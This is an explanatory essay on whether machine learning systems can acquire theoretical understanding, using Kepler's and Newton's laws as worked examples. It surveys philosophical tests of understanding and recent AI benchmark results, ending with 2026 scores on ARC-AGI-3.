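# Can Machine Learning Systems Acquire Theoretical Understanding?

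## What is theory-like knowledge?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs improve at a task by adjusting to data instead of following rules written in advance. For decades, researchers built these systems for *narrow tasks*, such as labelling photographs or playing one board game, where the inputs, outputs and measure of success are fixed. Newer models work across many tasks, and some people expect them or their successors to do what the best scientists do and find the few principles that explain many facts.

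*Theory-like knowledge* is a small set of connected principles from which one can derive many different facts, including facts that weren't used to learn the principles. *Theoretical understanding* is the ability to use such knowledge to predict, to explain, and to answer questions about changed conditions. Both go beyond accurate prediction, but the difference is easy to miss because a system with a theory and a system without one may give the same answers for a long time. The history of planetary astronomy contains a case where the answers differ, and the arithmetic is short enough to do by hand.

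### How a machine learning system learns

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the job of a learning system as approximating some function in the world, meaning a rule that takes an input to the right output. For a small example, suppose a programmer wants a program that calculates the time T a planet takes to orbit the Sun from its average distance a. She picks the general form T = c × aᵖ and leaves two numbers open, the *parameters* c and p. The *training data* are the distances and orbital periods of the six planets known in 1600, from Mercury out to Saturn.

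The program starts with arbitrary values for c and p, and the periods it predicts are badly wrong. Its *measure of error* is the squared difference between the predicted and true periods, averaged over the planets. The program adjusts each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the error, and repeats this until no small adjustment helps. If distances are in multiples of the Earth's distance from the Sun and periods are in years, c settles very near 1 and p very near 1.5.

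A neural network learns in the same way, but with a far more flexible formula. It passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and applies a simple nonlinear function, most often one that replaces negative results with zero. In Freeborn's example, the input is a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, represented as 784 numbers, and the output is a probability that the picture shows a cat. Large networks have billions of parameters, and with enough of them a network can approximate practically any continuous function.

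A machine learning system can also memorise its training data. A program that only stored those data would make no errors on them but would be no use on any other case. Researchers therefore keep back some examples, the *test data*, and judge the system on those. Memorising is a serious concern. Freeborn cites experiments from 2017 in which networks fitted completely random labels without error, which they could only have done by memorising them. The same kind of network still did well on unseen examples when the labels were real, so the ability to memorise does not stop a network from finding patterns where they exist.

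The planet program passes its test on Neptune, which astronomers did not recognise as a planet until 1846. Neptune is about 30.07 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Raising 30.07 to the power 1.5 gives an orbital period of 164.9 years, close to the true period of 164.8 years.

### Brahe, Kepler and Newton

The program has found Kepler's third law, which took people longer to discover. According to Fowler's *Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler*, the Danish nobleman Tycho Brahe set out in the late sixteenth century to record the positions of the planets ten times more accurately than the existing tables did. With good tables, one can look up where Mars has been and fill in between the entries to predict where it will be next month. Freeborn grants that this is some understanding, though very little, since Brahe had no principle that explained the numbers.

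Johannes Kepler, Tycho Brahe's assistant and successor, fitted an off-centre circle to four of Brahe's observations of Mars and then checked it against a fifth. In machine learning, the fifth observation would be called test data. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, the circle missed by eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon, while Brahe's data were accurate to one or two. Kepler therefore gave up the circle. He eventually arrived at three laws: a planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus; the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times; and the square of the planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Johannes Kepler* (2008) credits him with making planetary astronomy nearly a hundred times more accurate.

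For all that, Kepler had no answer to the question why orbits should be ellipses or why the power should be 3/2. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, who trained a network on simulated orbits to see whether it would get past this stage, point out that his model was also of no use for any problem other than predicting paths. Isaac Newton's law of gravity was. It holds that any two bodies attract each other with a force

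F = GMm / r²

where M and m are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant of nature. Kepler's third law follows from it in a few lines. Take a planet of mass m on a circular orbit of radius r around a body of mass M. It covers the circumference 2πr in the time T, so its speed is v = 2πr / T. Anything that moves in a circle accelerates towards the centre at v² / r, which here comes to 4π²r / T². Gravity has to supply exactly this acceleration, and gravity's pull per unit of the planet's mass is GM / r² (the planet's own mass m has dropped out, which is why heavy and light planets obey the same rule). Hence

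4π²r / T² = GM / r², and so T² = (4π² / GM) × r³.

The square of the period is proportional to the cube of the distance, as Kepler had found. But the formula now includes the mass of the central body, where the planet program had only a constant.

### A moon of Jupiter

Io is the innermost of Jupiter's four large moons. NASA's *Galilean Moons of Jupiter* (2009) gives its distance from the planet as 422,000 km and its orbital period as 1.769 days, or 42.5 hours. That distance is 0.00282 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which is 149.6 million km. The planet rule raises 0.00282 to the power 1.5 and predicts a period of 0.00015 of a year, or about 1.3 hours, which is too short by a factor of 32.

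Calculating Io's period from Newton's law requires Jupiter's mass, and it would be circular to get that mass from Io. We can instead use Callisto, the outermost of the four moons, which orbits at a distance of 1,883,000 km with a period of 16.689 days. Putting these figures into the rearranged formula, M = 4π²r³ / GT², gives a mass of 1.90 × 10²⁷ kg for Jupiter. With that mass and Io's distance, T = 2π√(r³ / GM) is 153,000 seconds, or 42.5 hours. Newton himself used the outermost moon to compare the masses of Jupiter and the Sun in the *Principia* (first published in 1687).

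| | Rule from the Sun's planets | Newton's law, with the central mass | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | 164.9 years | 164.9 years | 164.8 years |
| Io | 1.3 hours | 42.5 hours | 42.5 hours |

More training data of the same sort would not have helped. Every planet in the training data orbits the Sun, so the central mass never varies and its effect on the period cannot be inferred from the data. That effect is contained in a constant that happens to equal 1.

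A defender of the fitted rule can fairly reply that it also predicts Io's period without any mention of gravity. Kepler noticed in 1621 that his proportion holds among Jupiter's moons, so one can keep the power 1.5, fit a new constant to Callisto, and get the same 42.5 hours. But without a theory of gravity, the new constant is another unexplained number, unrelated to the Sun's and useful only for the periods of Jupiter's other moons. Newton's theory makes it a measurement of Jupiter's mass. He used that to calculate that a body at Jupiter's surface would weigh a little over twice what it weighs on Earth (the modern figure is about two and a half times), and the same law led him to conclude that Jupiter and Saturn must disturb each other's motions when they pass.

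The law also applies to things that are not in orbit. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the ground is. Newton calculated that if the Moon were stopped in its orbit, it would fall about 15 Paris feet (4.9 metres) in the first minute. The pull at the ground should be 60 × 60 times stronger. Since the distance a body falls grows with the square of the time, a stone there should fall the same 15 feet in one second. Pendulum measurements by the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens had shown that stones do. The law also predicts cases that nobody has observed. For example, at the Earth's distance from a star with half the Sun's mass, a year would last about 517 days. The planet rule can't predict this because it doesn't include the star's mass.

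Scholars disputed Newton's theory for most of the eighteenth century, largely because it offered no mechanism for gravity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Newton’s Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica* recounts. Einstein's theory of gravity later replaced it. Newton also had to take the inverse-square law as given. Carl Friedrich Gauss later showed that an influence spreading evenly from a point into three-dimensional space may naturally weaken with the square of the distance, which Freeborn counts as a further step in understanding. Theory-like knowledge therefore comes in degrees, and it can be very valuable even if it is strictly false.

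### Principles and shortcuts

There is a way to make "a small set of principles" more exact. Write L(D) for the number of bits it takes to list some data outright, L(H) for the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) for whatever one must still specify once the hypothesis is in hand. Freeborn, following an established method in statistics, counts a hypothesis as real compression only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

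A table of positions saves nothing by this measure. Kepler's laws save a lot, and Newton's law needs only a slightly longer H to cover moons, tides and falling stones as well. But brevity alone is not enough, since a collection of separate short rules may also be shorter than the full list. Freeborn therefore adds a condition from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis that evidence for one part of a unified hypothesis must support the other parts. For example, a pendulum measurement that agrees with Newton's law is a reason to trust the law about the Moon, but it has no bearing on a constant fitted separately to Callisto.

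A learner can also compress its data in the wrong way, by learning a *heuristic*, a shortcut that gives right answers on familiar cases without capturing why they are right. For example, a network might recognise an animal by its usual background. Heuristics fail *out of distribution*, that is, on cases that differ in kind from those in the training data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. Freeborn reports that it did well on nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. A case can lie far outside the range of the training data without differing in kind. Neptune is three times as far from the Sun as Saturn, well beyond anything in the planet program's training data, but the rule still held because Neptune also orbits the Sun.

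The pattern a learner finds depends partly on its *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when several fit the data. Given 2, 4, 6, a learner biased towards straight lines continues with 8, though infinitely many other continuations fit. The planet program had a very strong built-in bias, because its programmer allowed it only powers of the distance. People who hope that machines will produce theories often hope that they will acquire a *world model*, an internal representation of how some part of the world is built and changes. A program trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello has a world model of the board if it keeps track of which discs lie where.

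Such a model need not be in words or symbols. Psychologists speak of the intuitive theories of children, who expect an unsupported cup to fall long before they can state a principle about falling. Freeborn gives the examples of a child who can sort unfamiliar pets into cats and dogs, and a physicist who catches a ball without solving equations. He is willing to call this understanding, which seems right, but he deliberately defines his own term, "systematic understanding", thinly. It requires an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, but the model need not represent causes. The ball-catcher meets that standard but would probably still drop the ball on the Moon, whereas Newton's laws apply there with only the strength of gravity changed.

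### Using a theory, recovering a law, creating a theory

People who credit a machine with theoretical ability may have any of three claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

*Using a theory* means applying principles that people supplied. A pocket calculator can compute Io's period to three figures from T = 2π√(r³ / GM), but nobody concludes that it knows physics. A language model trained on physics textbooks does more, because it has to choose the right formula and find the right mass itself. Its correct answer about Io is evidence that it can use Newton's theory, but not that it could have discovered from a table of planets that the period varies as the 3/2 power of the orbital radius, since the textbooks state this.

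*Recovering a law* means finding a known law from data. The planet program did this in a small way, but with a great deal of help from its programmer. She had already decided that distance and period were the quantities to relate, that a planet's colour and size did not matter, and that the relation was a power. Kepler had to work all of that out himself, and his study of the orbit of Mars alone took four years. The programmer also knew the answer, so if the program had returned an exponent of 1.9, she would have looked for a fault, fixed it and run the program again until it gave the exponent she expected.

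*Creating a theory* means producing one that nobody had before. There is no known answer to guide the search, and the data often lack the quantities the theory needs. Newton's law of gravitation depends on mass, which appears in no table of planetary positions, and on the guess that the same force holds the Moon in its orbit and pulls a stone to the ground. A search limited to formulas in orbital size a and period T can't find one that includes mass M. A system might therefore recover every law in a physics textbook from well-chosen data and still give little sign that it could do what Newton did, because in each case somebody had already decided what to measure.

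## What would show that a system has theoretical understanding?

Anyone who claims that a machine uses, recovers or creates a theory has to say what evidence they would accept, and correct predictions are not enough. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) asks readers to imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle collision, the course of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. Scientists would be very glad to have such an oracle, but they would still want to know how it made its predictions and to get a feeling for what those predictions imply in cases they had not yet asked about.

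Philosophers and physicists have disagreed about what this extra thing is. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought understanding was a psychological by-product of science and did not concern philosophy. Others tied it to a particular technique. Lord Kelvin's test was whether he could make a mechanical model of the subject, and Erwin Schrödinger's was whether he could picture it. By Kelvin's standard, Newton did not understand gravity, because he had no mechanism for it.

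### An intelligible theory

For a standard that does not depend on any one technique, Krenn and colleagues turn to de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. These two philosophers treat pictures and unifying principles as tools, which may or may not help a given scientist. Their account comes down to two criteria:

1. Scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have an intelligible theory of it.
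2. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation.

Using Newton's theory, a physicist can see at once that if Jupiter were heavier, its moon Io would have to orbit faster, because only a faster moon can stay in the same orbit against a stronger pull. She does not need to calculate first that quadrupling Jupiter's mass would cut Io's period from 42.5 hours to about 21.

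The words "in a given context" matter because a theory can be intelligible to some scientists and not to others. According to a review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, different physicists have valued different qualities in a theory, and their skills determined which of these made it intelligible to them. Many of Newton's contemporaries found gravity baffling because his theory gave no mechanism for it, which bothers few students now.

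The planet program from the last section fails this test because it has no variable for Jupiter's mass and cannot register the change. A calculator with Newton's formula stored in it gets the new period right, but only by exact calculation. A language model seems to pass if it replies that Io would speed up, but there are two reasons for doubt. First, exact calculation is slow for people, so answering without it is a sign that they grasp the theory. A computer could calculate a thousand orbits exactly and report only the trend, and nobody could tell this from its answer. Second, the model could be repeating a sentence from a textbook.

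### Instruments, muses and agents

Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them find new ideas, and distinguished three roles. In the first two, people do the understanding. A computer can be a *microscope* that reveals what experiments cannot yet reach. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, uncovered new functions of the sugar chains attached to it. A computer can also be a *muse*. A computer search for crystal structures of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ where chemists expected densely packed NH₃. The chemists recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, a familiar process in acids and bases, and turned it into a general principle for matter under pressure, which they can apply without running a simulation.

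The remaining role is the *agent of understanding*, which generalises from observations and applies concepts to new phenomena by itself. In 2022 Krenn and colleagues knew of no such system. They proposed two conditions, either of which would be sufficient. One is that the machine meets the second criterion above and can also use the theory's consequences in a new context. The other is that it can transfer its understanding to a human expert. They based a test on this second condition, modelled on Alan Turing's. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student, and a referee then questions the teacher and student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher counts as understanding the theory.

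They did not think discovery was enough. A system might find the best battery material, but if chemists could not use the underlying principle anywhere else, the system would have added nothing to their understanding. They were also not satisfied with machines that rediscover known laws, because the builders, like the planet program's programmer, know the answer and may reveal it to the machine without noticing.

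*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) points out serious faults in the teaching test. An excellent teacher fails if the student is slow. A teacher and a student who are equally wrong may pass, because their explanations are equally bad. The result also depends on who the referee is. The paper proposes testing the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, and testing the teacher separately. Testing the teacher separately is necessary because a good textbook would also raise the student's marks.

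### What-if questions

Barman and colleagues, who include De Regt, turn his account into a test that people and machines can both take. It measures degrees of understanding with three types of question. For a weight bouncing on a spring, a *what-question* might be how stiff the spring is. Answering it requires only access to information. A *why-question*, such as why the weight bounces at all, requires an explanation. A *what-if question* requires using the explanation, for example to work out what would happen to the period if the spring were stiffer, or to the whole system if the spring broke. The usual formula includes stiffness but doesn't cover a broken spring, so answering the question about the broken spring depends on knowing when the formula stops applying.

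The proposed examination emphasizes what-if questions because someone may memorize an explanation without being able to use it. It also includes simpler questions to measure partial understanding. Experts in each field would write the questions and keep the answers off the internet as far as possible.

How much understanding is enough depends on who needs it. De Jong and De Haro (2025), in *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment*, give the example of a taxi driver who may understand a car well enough to drive it but be helpless when it breaks down. They match different sets of what-if questions to people who operate, design or find new uses for a technology. Assessing machines requires the same care, since a model that can answer a schoolchild's questions about springs may not be able to answer an engineer's.

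Researchers have begun to build tests of this sort for language models. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 220 open-ended what-if questions: 113 on science and technology, 79 on society and history, and 28 that mix the two. Each question has its own marking scheme, and no single conclusion counts as correct. That is sensible for history, where nobody can check the answer, but it means a well-written essay that only sounds right could score well. In physics, one can often calculate what would have happened, which makes it much harder for a model to score well by only sounding right.

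### Freeborn's four conditions

All of this concerns what a system can do. Freeborn also sets conditions on what is inside it. On his account a system understands some property of a target, such as the period of a moon, insofar as:

1. it contains an adequate model of some aspect of the target;
2. the model tracks the property without memorising it;
3. *bridge principles*, meaning stable rules of translation, connect the terms of the model to the things they stand for;
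4. the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

He tested this on Mars, with a small set of Tycho Brahe's observations that included twelve dated positions. One version of his program calculates a position in the sky directly from the date, by fitting one curve for longitude and another for latitude. The other version adjusts the size, shape and timing of an orbit around the Sun, calculates where Mars and the Earth are on a given date, and converts the direction from the Earth to Mars into a position in the sky.

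Both versions can fill in positions between the observations, so both satisfy the conditions for that property to some degree. But nothing in the curve-fitting version stands for a place in space, and no bridge principle connects that version to the shape of the orbit. The orbital version arrived at an eccentricity (a measure of how far an ellipse departs from a circle) of 0.096 and a period of 687.05 days. The modern values are 0.093 and 687 days. However, Freeborn had built Kepler's ellipse and law of equal areas into the program, so it only had to find the numbers. He accepts that this weakens the result, but adds that Kepler didn't search through every possible curve either.

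The third and fourth conditions also limit what an investigator may credit to the system. Bridge principles count only if they are fixed before use, run automatically in normal operation and contribute to what the system can do. If a researcher later extracts a quantity from a network with a separate analysis, the result may be evidence that the network carries that information, but it does not show that the system can derive anything from it.

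This rule is good but hard to apply. In another experiment, Freeborn trained a network on the values of a formula at 262,144 points in space. The surface where the network's output is zero had exactly one hole, like a doughnut, although nobody had given the network any information about holes. A separate program extracted the surface, and another step calculated the number of holes. Freeborn treats the extraction program as the investigator's tool in one note and as part of the system in the next. The network cannot count holes without those extra steps, so whether it "understands" that there is one depends on what he counts as part of the system.

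For the second condition he proposes a robustness test. Write p̂(S, ω) for the answer that system S gives in a situation ω, and let π be any change to the situation that should not affect the answer. A system that has not merely memorised should satisfy

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)).

If ω is a question about Io's period, π might give the distance in miles or rename the moon. Freeborn calls it a necessary condition that the answer stay the same after such changes. It is not sufficient, because a system that always answered "42.5 hours" would pass. A test also has to change things that do affect the answer.

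### A lookup table and a rule

We can measure the difference between memorising and finding a rule with *minimum description length*, the method behind the inequality L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D) from the last section. Suppose a camera records how far a stone has fallen down an airless shaft every tenth of a second for five seconds. If we round the acceleration of gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the stone has fallen 5 × t² centimetres after t tenths of a second, which gives 5, 20, 45 and so on up to 12,500. These 50 distances are the data D. Storing a whole number up to 12,500 takes 14 bits, since 2¹⁴ is 16,384, so L(D) is 50 × 14 = 700 bits.

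One hypothesis, the rule "5 × t²", takes perhaps 100 bits to write down in an agreed notation. Real measurements have errors. If each is wrong by a whole number of centimetres, up to 3 either way, there are seven possible errors, and 3 bits are enough to record which one occurred.

| Hypothesis H | L(H) | L(D \| H) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The table itself | 700 bits | 0 bits | 700 bits |
| The rule, exact data | 100 bits | 0 bits | 100 bits |
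| The rule, data with errors | 100 bits | 50 × 3 = 150 bits | 250 bits |

The table saves no space. The rule saves a lot, even with imperfect data, and the saving grows because each further reading adds 14 bits to the table but only 3 to the rule with its corrections. With five readings, however, the table needs 70 bits and the rule with its corrections needs 115. The rule is shorter only from the tenth reading on, which fits the ordinary suspicion of grand laws based on a handful of measurements.

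Shortcuts compress data too. Labeling 1,000 pictures as cows or camels takes 1,000 bits, one per picture. The rule "it is a cow if the background is green" might take 100 bits and be wrong about 20 pictures. It takes 10 bits to single out one picture in 1,000, so listing the exceptions takes 200 bits, for a total of 300 instead of 1,000. But the rule fails for a cow on a beach. Freeborn therefore treats compression as necessary but not sufficient, and also requires the pattern to persist when conditions change.

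### Behaviour or mechanism?

*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary systems that predict how far an object falls. LOOK-UP has a table of real measurements and answers 83% of the questions in a test correctly. EQUATION calculates ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Dr Decode disagrees, because only EQUATION contains the relation between time and distance. The two doctors agree on all the facts, but Dr Benchmark thinks understanding consists in performance, while Dr Decode thinks performance is only indirect evidence of it.

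Barman and colleagues argue for judging understanding by behaviour. Teachers find out whether students understand by setting them problems, without looking into their brains, and there is no obvious reason why only one kind of mechanism could produce understanding. So one can't deny that a language model understands just because it "guesses the next word". Barman and colleagues also distinguish understanding from the feeling of understanding, which is unreliable in people.

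The most damaging objection is that a lookup table with the right entries can pass any finite examination. The philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine might use such tables to mimic intelligence while understanding nothing. Dr Benchmark can reply that the examiner should ask about a time that isn't in the table, where EQUATION succeeds and LOOK-UP fails. But this works only if the examiner knows what is in the table, and nobody knows that for a model trained on a large part of the internet. The comparison with students doesn't help much either. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. A high score is good evidence of legal understanding in a human candidate because it usually goes with experience and an ability to handle new cases, but a machine with the same score won't necessarily have either.

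Those who demand evidence about the mechanism face an equally strong objection, because a system may contain the right representation without using it. If someone regularly misapplied Newton's law, we would hesitate to say they understood it, even if a scan showed that their brain encoded the formula. The methods for finding representations in networks are also unreliable and often rely on correlations.

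The best approach is to rely mainly on behaviour and look inside the system when behaviour can't settle the question. To claim that a machine uses a theory is to claim that it can do certain things, so an internal model that never affects its answers doesn't support the claim. But sometimes a theory and a collection of shortcuts would give the same answers to every question anyone can think to ask. Suppose researchers then find a quantity inside a network that tracks the mass of the central body. If altering it changes the predicted orbital periods exactly as Newton's law requires, they have learned where the answers come from and met the objection that the representation might be unused.

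Chen and colleagues discuss two further requirements that some philosophers set: conscious experience and the right causal history. None of the three claims about theories depends on whether a machine has conscious experience, but its causal history matters for two of them.

### Six criteria

None of these authors offers a single list of tests that covers all three claims, so the six criteria below combine what they ask for. Each criterion comes with a way to pass its test without understanding, because most mistaken claims of understanding are likely to arise this way.

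*Scope* means that the system's answers hold out of distribution. To test it, researchers withhold a whole kind of case from training, such as every moon, and then ask about moons. The test is worthless if the withheld cases only look different. For example, Neptune is far beyond Saturn, yet the planet program got it right. As a control, researchers can put the same questions to a crude method, such as extending a fitted curve or copying the most similar training case. If the crude method passes, the test was too easy. Tests of language models can also suffer from *contamination*, which means that the answers, or strong hints of them, appear in the training data or in what people show the system. Io's period is in many books, so a fair test has to use invented moons.

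The what-if questions test *intervention*, which means being right about changed conditions. This differs from noticing correlations. Among the six planets known in 1600, the two heaviest have the longest years, but making Mars as heavy as Jupiter would shorten its year by only about eight hours. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes P(p | X = x) for the probability of p when we observe that X has the value x, and P(p | do(X = x)) for its probability when we set X to that value. Freeborn mentions this as a possible basis for a stronger, causal kind of understanding but does not develop the idea. A system may pass by remembering popular what-if questions or by using a rule of thumb such as "heavier means faster". To control for this, testers can ask for amounts, include changes that make no difference, and alter the law itself. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance,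 a circular orbit twice as wide would take four times as long, instead of 2.8 times.

*Economy* means that few principles yield many results. We can test for it with the description length above or, if nobody can read a network's weights as a formula, by checking whether the amount it has to store keeps growing with the number of examples. A formula can look shorter than it is if we don't count its designers' choice of variables, or a new constant for every planet with moons. The test should therefore count every constant, exception and human choice, and then check that the parts support one another. If we tell the system that Callisto takes longer to orbit than it had assumed, it should lower its estimates of both Jupiter's mass and what a stone weighs there. Checking these connections matters because Freeborn suspects that networks usually understand things in fragments.

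A system shows *transfer* if it reuses its principles to answer new questions, as Krenn and colleagues require of an agent of understanding. For example, researchers might train it on orbits and then ask it how fast a stone falls. Many systems receive additional training before the second test, so they could pass by learning the new task from scratch. Researchers should therefore allow no further training, or a small fixed amount, give the same amount to a copy of the system that was never trained on orbits, and count only the difference in performance between the two systems as transfer.

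*Articulation* means stating the principles so that others can check them. The test is to ask for an explanation, but a model could recite a perfect account of Newton's law while basing its predictions on something else. To rule this out, a person or a simple program should apply the stated principles to new cases without other help. The results must match both the facts and the system's own answers. If the system's answers are right but its stated principles are wrong, it may still have the kind of wordless understanding that lets someone catch a ball, but nobody else can examine or improve that understanding.

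*Provenance* means that neither the training data nor people supplied the result. It is necessary only for claims of discovery. A system's history matters for these claims because two systems may print the same correct theory when only one of them found it. Chen and colleagues discuss history instead because a system's connection to real strawberries may help determine whether its label "class 949" is about strawberries. The test for provenance is to search the training data for the result. Even if the search finds nothing, the system may have had help, because the data may contain the idea in other words, the question may reveal the answer, or someone may have picked the one good answer out of a thousand. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the data and the measure of success in advance, searching for equivalent statements as well as exact ones, and recording every human choice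 and failed attempt. They can also train a model only on texts from before a discovery, as has been proposed for relativity, or ask questions that nobody can answer yet. Barman and colleagues favour such open questions, which scientists could mark once the answers are known.

The three claims need different combinations of these.

| | Using a theory | Recovering a law | Creating a theory |
|---|---|---|---|
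| Scope | Required | Required within the law's own range | Required |
| Intervention | Required | Only for quantities in the law | Required |
| Economy | Comes with the theory | Required | Required |
| Transfer | Required | Not required | Required |
| Articulation | Comes with the theory | Required | Required |
| Provenance | Not required | Nobody gave the system the law | Nobody had the theory |

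Creating a theory is the strongest claim and needs all six requirements. The other two columns are harder to rank, because using a theory means applying it to new questions, while a recovered law may have hardly any other uses. A calculator fails at transfer because its user has to choose the formula for every new problem. A system that recovered Kepler's third law from a table of planets could meet every requirement in the middle column and still, like Kepler himself, be unable to work out the length of a year around a star with half the Sun's mass.

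## How has machine learning moved beyond narrow tasks?

For most of its history, machine learning produced one program per task. AlexNet, a neural network that won a well-known image-labelling contest in 2012, sorted photographs into 1,000 categories and had one output for each. Adding a category meant changing the network and retraining it.

Such a network did generalise within its task. In a 2018 argument described in a University of Houston news release, the philosopher Cameron Buckner pointed out that a chair looks very different from the front and from behind. A network that recognises both views has to disregard differences of angle, size and position. Buckner took this as a demonstration of how abstract knowledge can come from experience. The abstraction is modest. It keeps the network's answer the same under changes that shouldn't matter, as Freeborn's robustness test requires, but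 nobody could derive a further fact about chairs from it.

### One algorithm, then one model

AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind announced in 2017, made the learning algorithm more general. Its network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program plays both sides of a game, using these numbers to search ahead for good moves. It then adjusts the network so that the probabilities come closer to the results of the search, and the estimate closer to the actual result of the game. AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) this way, without studying human games, and beat the strongest existing program in each.

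But DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. The chess network could not make a move in Go, because its inputs and outputs were designed for a board of 8 by 8 squares and Go uses a grid of 19 by 19 points. The programmers also supplied the rules, and all three games have two players, no hidden information and a clear result.

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI described in 2020, handled many tasks with one set of weights. OpenAI trained it on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. If a user typed a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, GPT-3 would usually continue with its French translation. With different examples, it answered trivia questions or corrected grammar. Its weights didn't change between these uses, so whatever it picked up from the examples lasted only as long as the prompt. Researchers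 now call such a system a *foundation model*, meaning a large model trained on broad data and applied to many tasks.

OpenAI's arithmetic tests show roughly how far this generality went. After a few worked examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without a mistake and got about 80% of three-digit sums right, but only about a quarter of four-digit sums and a tenth of five-digit ones. It had not just memorised the three-digit answers, since OpenAI found fewer than 1% of those sums in the training text. Yet a child who knows how to carry can add numbers of any length and is only slightly more likely to slip on longer ones. GPT-3's accuracy fell much more sharply, so although it had learned more than a table of sums, it had not learned the general rule for addition.

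### Reasoning at length

GPT-3 struggled partly because it had to answer immediately, without working through the problem first. In 2022, researchers found that language models did better when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and its successor o3 learned to do this through training. Roughly, the model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This is *reinforcement learning*, the general method AlphaZero used, except that the reward is for correct answers rather than won games.

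The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that o1 and o3 were the first language models to show any ability to solve problems unlike those in their training. Its evidence was ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles from 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, so memorised answers don't help. In March 2026, the latest language models still did badly on these puzzles if they had to answer without this kind of reasoning.

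According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the new ability worked only in subjects that the underlying model already knew well and in which a program could check answers exactly. Programming and much of mathematics meet both conditions, but a program cannot check a history essay exactly.

High scores on the puzzles also became harder to interpret. A developer can have a model generate and solve similar puzzles, then train on the solutions that a checker accepts until the training data cover nearly everything the test could contain. The foundation suspects that something like this happened to its first two sets of puzzles, deliberately or not. Models receive the puzzles as grids of whole numbers. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning, although the prompt had not given the colours.

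### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the puzzles with games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls this the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to find out what the keys do, which shapes are objects and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games. The foundation keeps another 110 games private.

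The designers tried to make the games new. Applying the reasoning behind description length, they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs joined together. If it could, the games probably had too much in common. They also rejected levels that random play would solve more often than once in 10,000 attempts. Ten members of the public tried each game without having seen it before, and at least two of them had to finish it.

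If a good human player completes a level in h actions and a system takes a actions, the system scores (h / a)² for that level, with a cap a little above the human standard. A system that takes ten times as many actions as the human therefore scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its position in the game, so a system that completes only the first three of five levels, in as many actions as the human, scores (1 + 2 + 3) / 15, or 40%. A system that completes all five but takes twice as many actions as the human on each scores 25%. A score of 30% thus doesn't mean that a system solved 30% of the games.

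The best scores on one of the private sets rose very quickly. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
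|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

All four models played through ARC Prize's own minimal Standard *harness*, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can keep between turns. In this harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% when ARC Prize also tested it in a second harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long histories.

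Many reports compare that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points more than its best result in the first. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar improvement for Sol.

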